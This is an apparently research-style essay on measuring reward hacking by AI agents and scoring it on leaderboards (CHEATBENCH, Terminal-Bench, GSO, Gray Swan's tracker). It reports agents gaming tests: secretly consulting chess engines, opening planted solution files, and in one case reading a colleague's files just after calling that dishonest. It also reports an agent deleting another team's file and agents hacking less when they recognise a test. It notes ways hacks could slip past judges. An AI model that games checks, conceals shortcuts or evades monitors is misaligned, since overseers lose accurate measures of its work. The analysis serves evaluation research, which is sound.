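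Even under the strict prompt, agents had no real way to stop, because the software kept returning failed submissions for another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by requesting human help, GPT-5's hack rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The objection is therefore fairly strong for GPT-5 and o3, which mostly stopped hacking once they had an acceptable alternative. It is weaker for Opus 4.1, which usually kept hacking, and for the remaining hacks by GPT-5 and o3, because an agent that can report a broken test and has been told to do so doesn't need to disguise the fault.

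### One sentence in a chess prompt

A similar dispute arose over chess in September 2026, when Dean Valentine published *Astra and Fable still hack on simple variants of alignment evals from 2025* on the forum LessWrong. Valentine's test, from the research group Goodhart Labs, again has the agent play White against Stockfish, though the prompt doesn't name the opponent. The agent gets one game with no take-backs and scores only if it wins. A service on the same machine gives access to a chess engine, and asking the engine to search for a move during the game counts as a hack. According to echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (2026), a consultant's account of the test and a small follow-up, GPT-6 Astra used the engine in all ten of its first games and in eight of ten on an updated build.

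Phan and colleagues criticised the prompt, which described the test to the agent as a measure of its ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". No language model can do that through its own play, so they argued that the agent couldn't tell what it was expected to do. In their replication, they replaced this description with a sentence about measuring "chess ability with other players" and changed nothing else. Astra's hack rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to 0%, with 20 games in each condition. If the wording had made no difference, a gap as large as Fable's would occur about 2% of the time.

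The opponent was still Stockfish, so the agent still couldn't win fairly. The new sentence changed only what the agent had reason to believe about the test. It removed the impossible goal and also presented the game as a contest between players, where everyone understands that engines are off limits. The experiment doesn't show which of these two changes mattered.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, a later replication by Hoang (2026), kept the sentence about beating the best algorithms and changed only the description of what the test measured. Under Valentine's original prompt, Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final message. When the prompt linked "your own ability" to a definition that limited it to the agent's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games and lost them all. When "your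 own reasoning" replaced "your ability", Astra used the engine in one of ten games, winning one and losing nine.

The goal was still impossible in both versions, but the hacks almost disappeared. Unclear rules therefore seem to explain Astra's behaviour better than impossibility does. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count an available engine as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long objected in a reply to the post that people who rely on an AI need it to do the intended thing before they know which phrasing works. Hoang had tried 41 versions of the prompt to find the best ones, which few users would do.

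These games also give an unusually direct estimate of how much a hack helps. Astra won 95% of its games with the engine and none of the five it played under the longer definition, so the benefit was probably close to 95 percentage points. Five games is a small sample, but echohive adds ten more in a slightly different setup. The 95-word prompt for those games asked for honesty and integrity without mentioning engines, and Astra lost all ten without using the engine. If the two sets are comparable, fifteen losses in fifteen games put a 95% upper bound of about 18% on its win rate without the engine.

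Without the extra prompt, Astra used the engine in three of echohive's ten baseline games, compared with 18 of Valentine's 20. The two sets of games used the same task and model, but different software to run the agent and a different setting for how much the model reasoned. One of the three agents announced that it would consult Stockfish, then made 63 engine searches and won. This fits Hoang's view that some agents think the engine is allowed.

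### Winning positions in chess and Go

*CHEATBENCH*, by Phan and colleagues, instead starts the agent in a favourable position, taken from 30 hard chess puzzles and 20 Go positions, and tells it to win a tournament game against another model's agent. The opponent is actually Stockfish for chess or KataGo, a strong Go engine, but repeated engine searches indicate that the agent can win with the right moves. The agent can reset the position up to six times within an hour. Its instructions encourage it to look through the game's files, where the opponent's settings include the address of a service that evaluates positions and ranks moves.

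The benchmark separates finding this opportunity from using it. An agent can read the settings, learn about the address and even check that the service is running without this counting as a hack. It hacks if it asks the service for help with a move, seeks help from another engine, or edits the game or opponent files, even if the attempt fails.

| Model | Hack rate in chess and Go | Average over all ten categories |
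|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

Hack rates vary much more between models in these games than in the re-run of *ImpossibleBench*, so the games distinguish better between models. But a model's hack rate can change with the agent software and the prompt. When Phan and colleagues replaced each developer's own agent software with a general-purpose program, Muse Spark's hack rate in the games rose from 50% to 94% and Astra's from 25% to 57.5%, while Kimi K3's fell by more than half. Reminders also had uneven effects. In chess, adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced Astra's hack rate to 0%, but Gemini still hacked 86.7% of its games.

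Each hack rate combines two quantities:

hack rate = share of episodes in which the agent finds the opportunity × share of those in which it uses it

A model that finds the engine in half its games and always uses it has the same 50% hack rate as one that always finds it and uses it half the time, though only the second shows any restraint. Phan and colleagues compare how often models find a hack with how often they use it for four other kinds of task, but not for the board games. The zeros for Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could therefore have different causes. Opus 5.5 hacked in 62% of its mathematical research tasks but in 20% or less of the tasks in every other category, so restraint is a plausible explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked every time in five categories, so it more likely overlooked the engine, didn't know how to use it or didn't need it.

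A hack-free win rate would help show whether either model needed the engine to win, but the benchmark's appendices give no win rates for chess or Go. For Grok 4.7, the rate would be undefined because it hacked in every game.

Without wins, nobody can tell how much the engine helped either, or whether the models could have won the games in practice. A language model may be unable to win a position that an engine can win. The honest win rate would then be near zero again, as in the Palisade study, even though the agent had good reason to think it could win.

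Many of the benchmark's other tasks cannot be won honestly. Phan and colleagues required only that success appear possible. In a jigsaw task, the checker accepts only a planted eight-digit number and rejects the correct count of about a thousand pieces. In a drawing competition, every valid entry stays in sixth place. A protein-design checker accepts only sequences from a planted list, so even an excellent original design fails.

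This hides the contradiction at the start, but agents run into it as they work. In one protein-design run, Claude Opus 5 searched for a colleague's files after all seven designs it submitted were rejected. It wrote that copying them would misrepresent its abilities, then read them in its next command. That is much stronger evidence of a knowing violation than a pass on a contradictory coding test. In the jigsaw task, however, an agent that has counted correctly and still gets a rejection has good reason to suspect the checker, so the repair objection applies again.

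An agent may have a low hack rate because it recognised that it was being tested. Phan and colleagues found no sign of this, since agents that said they suspected a test hacked in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the rest. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, may be different. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a Goodhart Labs test with a planted shortcut, in which Fable 5.2 hacked 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Across all of Goodhart Labs' planted-shortcut tests, Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% and Opus 5.5 about 30%, so Opus 5.5's clean record at chess and Go doesn't extend to these tasks.

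## How public leaderboards treat hacked wins

A leaderboard summarizes each agent's games in one or two numbers, and how it counts hacked wins can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose three agents play 100 games each. Agent A never hacks and wins 50. Agent B hacks in 50 games and wins 40 of them, then wins 45 of the 50 it plays fairly. Agent C gives up at the start of every game, so it neither hacks nor wins.

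| Treatment of hacked wins | Resulting quantity | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wins | Overall win rate | 50% | 85% | 0% |
| Score them zero | Clean win share | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Drop all hacked games | Hack-free win rate | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Publish only how often agents hack | Hack rate | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Agent B leads if a leaderboard counts hacked wins or excludes hacked games, and agent A leads if it scores hacked wins as zero. On hack rate alone, agent A ties with agent C, which hasn't really played. Some leaderboards avoid choosing by publishing two of these measures side by side. Most current examples come from programming benchmarks, but the arithmetic is the same for games.

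### Zero for a hacked win

A benchmark that doesn't check for hacks counts hacked wins as wins, so a developer can raise an agent's score by making the agent better at finding flaws in the benchmark. In the capture-the-flag study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the average model scored 41.5% with hacked wins included, against a clean win share of 26.1%.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal, used to have this problem. Its tasks are public and its agents have internet access, so an agent can look up the solution. The team announced that any run with a hack would score zero on the version 2.0 leaderboard. An AI agent reads every passing run to check for hacks, and submitters can challenge its findings.

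The team reserves the word "cheating" for tampering by the people who submit an agent, and it removes their entries. One company stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. Another uploaded the test files along with its agent, apparently by accident, and the team invited it to resubmit. The agent ForgeCode is harder to classify. It starts each job by writing itself an instruction file, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it there. The team set those runs to zero but doesn't mention removing the entry. An entry on this kind of leaderboard combines a model with the submitter's own software, so its score can change even if the model stays the same.

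Zeroed runs stay in the denominator, so the result is the clean win share. The judge can skip every failed run, since it would score zero anyway. But then nobody counts the failed runs that involved hacking, and readers need that count to calculate the hack rate or the hack-free win rate.

A widely used index of coding agents now applies the same rule. Artificial Analysis added hack detection in August 2026, three months after the index began, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The current version, from November, is an equally weighted average of three benchmarks. Hack checks cover two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode-AA 2.0, which tests agents on changes to real open-source software. In the third, agents answer questions about existing code and fail a task if they change the project's files.

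Artificial Analysis uses different detectors for the two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the full record of each passing attempt, along with the task's tests and reference solution. On FrontierCode, a program first searches for fixed signs of a hack. An attempt automatically scores zero for some signs, such as opening the official fix. If a passing attempt shows only weaker signs, such as downloading from a copy of the project, Claude Opus 5.5 decides whether it was a hack. Because of these differences, the company advises readers to compare hack rates only within a benchmark.

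The Terminal-Bench judge has to decide whether the agent obtained the answer or only the knowledge to work it out. An agent passes if it reads a library's documentation and writes a correct program, but fails if it downloads the reference solution, even if it rewrites that solution in its own words. Searching for the solution isn't a hack if the agent finds nothing and then solves the task. Kouremetis and colleagues counted such a search as a hack, so their hack rates would be lower under this rule.

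Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of all attempts that passed but then lost their score for a hack. In the earlier formulas, this is qv, the hacked share multiplied by the hacked win rate. On Terminal-Bench, where every attempt either passes or fails, adding it to the clean win share gives the overall win rate.

FrontierCode gives partial credit, so the conversion is less exact. An attempt that passes all the essential checks scores between 70% and 100%. If 6% of attempts lose such a score for a hack, the benchmark's average falls by 4.2 to 6 points, and the index falls by 1.4 to 2 points. A zero can also mean an error, a timeout or a refusal on safety grounds, so the company reports refusals separately.

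### What readers can recover from an adjusted score

Publishing the overall win rate beside the clean win share gives readers a range for honest ability, though only under an extra assumption. Honest ability is c + qh, where h is the agent's chance of winning the hacked games fairly. The overall win rate is c + qv. If hacks never make an agent less likely to win, h is no higher than v, and so:

clean win share ≤ honest ability ≤ overall win rate

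For agent B, that range is 45% to 85%. Without the assumption, the upper limit is c + q, or 95%, and readers need a count of failed hacks to calculate it. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it can fail if an agent wastes time looking for a hack, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in the drone-design game.

Scoring detected hacks as zero also does little to discourage hacking in games that an agent would lose anyway. If a hack works with probability v and the judge catches a share d of hacked wins, hacking scores (1 − d)v points on average, while fair play scores h, the agent's honest chance of winning. If the hack always works and the judge catches nine out of ten, hacking scores higher on average whenever h is below 10%. Agents don't normally make this calculation about a leaderboard, but a developer who trains or selects agents for their scores would favour those that behave as if they did.

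A penalty below zero would remove the incentive. If each detected hack costs k points, the average return on a hack is v[(1 − d) − dk]. In a game the agent can't win fairly, the return disappears when:

k = (1 − d) / d

To cancel the expected gain from hacking, the penalty for a detected hack has to be about 0.11 points, or a ninth of a win, if the judge catches 90% of hacks, and a full point if it catches 50%. The two judges in the study by Zhong and colleagues caught between 42% and 65% of the hacks on tasks from real software projects, so a penalty based on similar judges would have to be large, and it would also lower the score of any honest agent that was wrongly flagged. Terminal-Bench and Artificial Analysis both score detected hacks as zero, with no further penalty.

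A developer can raise the clean win share in at least two ways without making the model better or more honest. One is to make hacks harder for the judge to recognise, since a missed hack counts as a fair win. The other is to add an instruction against hacking to the agent's software for the benchmark only. In the capture-the-flag study, the milder of two such instructions raised the average clean win share by ten points. The agent behaves better during the test, but customers who get it without the instruction may see the old behaviour.

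### GSO's adjusted column

GSO, a benchmark of more than 100 tasks in making real software run faster, shows both an ordinary score and one adjusted for hacks. An attempt succeeds if the program still works correctly and the agent achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. To detect hacks, Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, give GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the agent's change and a short guide to what counts as gaming the benchmark. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and the majority verdict stands. They refined the guide by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand.

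On GSO, an average of 30% of a model's solutions were hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that also met the speed requirement and counted as wins, because most hacks were too crude to match an expert's speed-up. If GSO counted only successful hacks, as Artificial Analysis does, it would report a hack rate of 1% to 5% for models that hacked 30% of the time on average.

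The GSO leaderboard describes its "Hack-Adjusted" column as the score after a penalty for detected hacks. If the penalty turns each hacked success into a failure, the column is the clean win share. When Shetty and Jain switched the adjustment on, OpenAI's o3 fell from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. Hacks made up at most 5% of attempts at that speed requirement, so about five tasks or fewer were enough to move a model four or five places, and a few errors by the judge could move it as far.

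Such errors are likely in borderline cases. In one change that the detector flagged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to check whether the numbers in a list were consecutive, but its code looked only at the first, middle and last entries. The code is fast and passes the tests, but it returns the wrong data for some lists. A programmer in a hurry could write the same code without meaning to fool a test. A developer could use such shortcuts to raise the adjusted score, if the shortcuts looked enough like ordinary optimisation to get past the judge.

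### Dropping the hacked games

Roth and colleagues excluded hacked games when calculating the hack-free win rates on their text-game leaderboard, and METR did something similar for one of its three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This rule is the easiest to exploit because of the selection effect. An agent can remove a loss from the calculation by attempting a hack, even one that fails, in a game it is about to lose.

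Suppose agent A wins 50 of 100 games fairly and opens the answer file at the end of 40 of its 50 losses, but never uses what it reads. Excluding those 40 games raises its hack-free win rate from 50% to 83% (50 wins out of 60), while its clean win share stays at 50%. The only sign of the trick is the 40% hack rate, so a hack-free win rate should always be reported with a hack rate. This can happen without any developer planning it, because many agents search for hacks when they are losing.

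### Ranking by hack rate alone

The security company Gray Swan launched a public ranking by hack rate on December 1, 2026. The ranking is part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 safety benchmarks, and includes 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent hacked, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. At the other end, Gemini 3.8 Flash hacked in 62.8% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

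The order near the top is uncertain. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5's rate as 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Agents ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, Astra's 0.8% would be one hacked run out of 125. Sol's 1.1% is possible only if some scenarios had more, but both figures probably still reflect very few hacks. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for chance to explain. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 also had some of the highest hack rates on *CHEATBENCH*.

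The tracker's front page shows hack rates beside results for other hazards, such as safeguards against help with chemical weapons, but not beside task success. A reader therefore can't tell from that page whether an agent with a low hack rate did the work honestly or failed to do it. Astra is very capable, so a lack of skill at finding hacks probably doesn't explain its rate, but the model could have been so cautious that it left tasks unfinished. Either lack of skill or excess caution could explain the same rate in a weaker model.

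Some of the scenarios also test for more than hacked wins. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was using. The harm to that team matters more than whether the agent achieved its goal. A hack-free win rate would measure only part of what a customer cares about in such a scenario, but it would still show whether careful agents got the job done.

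A developer could lower an agent's hack rate by making it give up sooner, or by training it to recognise tests, since some models hack much less in tests they recognise. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train a model on them directly. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

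### Hack rates without success rates in Terminal Bench

Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench (Roth and colleagues, August 2026), which shares two of its three authors with the text-game benchmark, also reports hack rates without success rates. It adds a folder called admin, containing the reference solution and the tests, to all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and monitoring software records any access to these files. A README in the folder explains what the files are for, though its text, as printed in the paper, doesn't explicitly forbid opening them.

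Five models attempted each task once under each of five prompts. The first prompt was the original task. The second, a general warning, said that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it. The third, a leak warning, mentioned an information leak without saying where it was. The last two prompts forbade the agent to open solution or test files, or to read the admin folder.

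| Model | Nothing added | General warning | Leak warning | No solutions or tests | No admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, because a designer who knew about a specific flaw could fix it. With this warning, four of the models hacked roughly half as often as they did with nothing added to the prompt, while Gemini hacked more. In one run with this warning, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and decided it was "valid problem-solving".

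The paper gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether Gemini's many hacks won it any extra tasks, whether the warnings made the other models less successful, or whether Kimi K3 has the lowest hack rate because it is honest or because it seldom reached the folder. They also can't work out which models are on the Pareto frontier, because that requires both a success rate and a hack rate for each model.

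When the prompt banned opening the admin folder by name, Kimi, Opus and Sol never opened it in the 87 or 88 runs each completed. The missing success rates for those runs would measure honest ability almost directly, provided that the ban didn't change how the models worked and that they used no other hacks. Comparing those rates with the clean win share and hack-free win rate from the runs with nothing added to the prompt would test both quantities on 89 tasks, whereas the capture-the-flag study had only 23.

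The data for this comparison already exist. Terminal-Bench's own checker scored every run, and Roth and colleagues used those scores to sort the tasks by difficulty. They also released all 2,225 transcripts, so another researcher could make the comparison without paying for new runs.

The success rates might also show whether these hacks were a last resort. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, often before an agent could have known that it would fail. If many of those agents could have solved the task themselves, scoring their runs zero would put the clean win share well below the rate at which they could win without hacking. But hack rates were higher on harder tasks, which suggests that agents also hacked because they needed to.

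Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the monitoring covers only the planted files, so other hacks go unrecorded. To reduce the number of these other hacks, they chose version 2.1 of the benchmark, for which the maintainers had revised 28 tasks after a community review.

The lower bound applies only to hacks in the modified tasks. Most of the hacks it counts would have been impossible without the admin folder, so the original tasks could easily have a lower hack rate. It also isn't a lower bound on dishonesty, because it includes hacks that the agent disclosed. In one run with nothing added, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the job without them. That run counts the same as one in which the agent copied the solution and didn't mention it.

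### Points and harm in earlier text games

Researchers faced a similar choice of scoring rule before hack rates existed. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) labelled the morally significant actions in 25 text adventure games. An agent earned points for progress, and the environment separately recorded the harm it did. The harmful actions were legal moves, and the game sometimes rewarded them, so they weren't hacks. But an agent that gives up early does little harm, just as agent C never hacks.

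To correct for this, Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the harm an agent did divided by the share of the game it completed. The equivalent for a hacking benchmark would be the number of hacks per fair win. An agent can't improve this ratio by doing nothing, because the ratio is undefined when there are no fair wins. However, it doesn't show how often an agent hacks or wins. An agent with 2 hacks and 4 fair wins in 100 games has the same ratio as one with 20 hacks and 40 fair wins. The ratio is also unstable for agents with few fair wins, because a single extra win can halve it.

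*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, built from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The benchmark measures points and several kinds of harm separately. The researchers looked for ways to make agents less harmful without losing many points. They found some tension between scoring points and avoiding harm, but agents could improve on both.

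Researchers can test one agent under several settings to draw a trade-off curve, which shows how much success the agent loses with each reduction in harm. The capture-the-flag study gives three points on a curve for hacking. The standard ban reduced hacks and raised the clean win share, while the severe ban reduced hacks further but slightly lowered the clean win share. Roth and colleagues' five Terminal Bench prompts would give a curve for each model if the success rates were added.

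A curve takes several times as many runs as a single score, and it doesn't always produce a ranking. If two models' curves cross, one model is better for a user who can tolerate some hacks and the other for a user who can't. The curve's shape also depends on which settings the researchers try, so a developer could choose prompts that suit its own model.

### One score or two columns

The main argument for a single score is that buyers sort by the first column and developers advertise their rank in it, so a hack rate in a second column is easy to ignore. In the Artificial Analysis index, a hack lowers the main score even if nobody reads the methodology. A single score also determines which of two models ranks higher, which two columns often can't do.

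The argument for two columns is that any single score weighs skill against honesty, usually without stating the weights. The clean win share is w − qw, where w is the hack-free win rate and q is the hack rate, so hacking lowers an agent's score by qw. An agent that wins 90% of its fair games loses 9 points if it hacks 10% of the time, while one that wins 20% loses only 2 points. An agent that never wins fairly loses nothing, however often it hacks. This penalty is sensible in a measure of fair wins, but few people would choose it as a measure of honesty.

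An explicit formula, such as the hack-free win rate minus λ times the hack rate, would at least show how heavily hacking counts against winning. On the text-game leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would rank above GPT-5.4 for any λ below 6, but GLM-5.1 would do so only for λ below about 0.26. A company that wants a puzzle solver could reasonably choose a very different λ from one that wants an agent to manage its accounts, so a leaderboard has no good basis for choosing one value for everybody.

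A leaderboard can get most of the benefit of both designs by ranking agents on the clean win share and showing the hack rate next to it. Hacks then lower an agent's rank, and readers who care more about honesty can sort by hack rate. The clean win share is better for ranking than the hack-free win rate because an agent can't raise it by hacking in games it is about to lose. However, an agent can still improve both numbers by behaving well only when it recognises the test, or by hacking without being detected.

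### What a results table needs

Readers who disagree with a leaderboard's choice of scoring rule could apply another if they had the underlying counts. GSO released its evaluation logs and transcripts in December 2025, but few readers will reconstruct the counts from thousands of pages of logs. A results table should therefore include:

- **The four outcomes.** The number of games won without a hack, lost without a hack, won with a hack and lost with a hack. For agent B, these are 45, 5, 40 and 10, and every rate in the opening table follows from them.
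- **Games and trajectories.** The four counts for each game position, along with the number of trajectories that contain at least one hack. Neither the hack rate per game nor the rate per trajectory can be worked out from the other.
- **Difficulty.** The same counts at each level of difficulty. The levels should come from the design of the game or from runs in which no hack was available.
- **Detection.** What counted as a hack, which runs the judge or monitor examined, and how often it was wrong in a sample that people checked by hand.
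- **Uncertainty.** A confidence interval for each rate, calculated by resampling whole trajectories, because games in the same trajectory aren't independent. The table should also give the number of runs that crashed, timed out or ended in a refusal, and how each affected the score.
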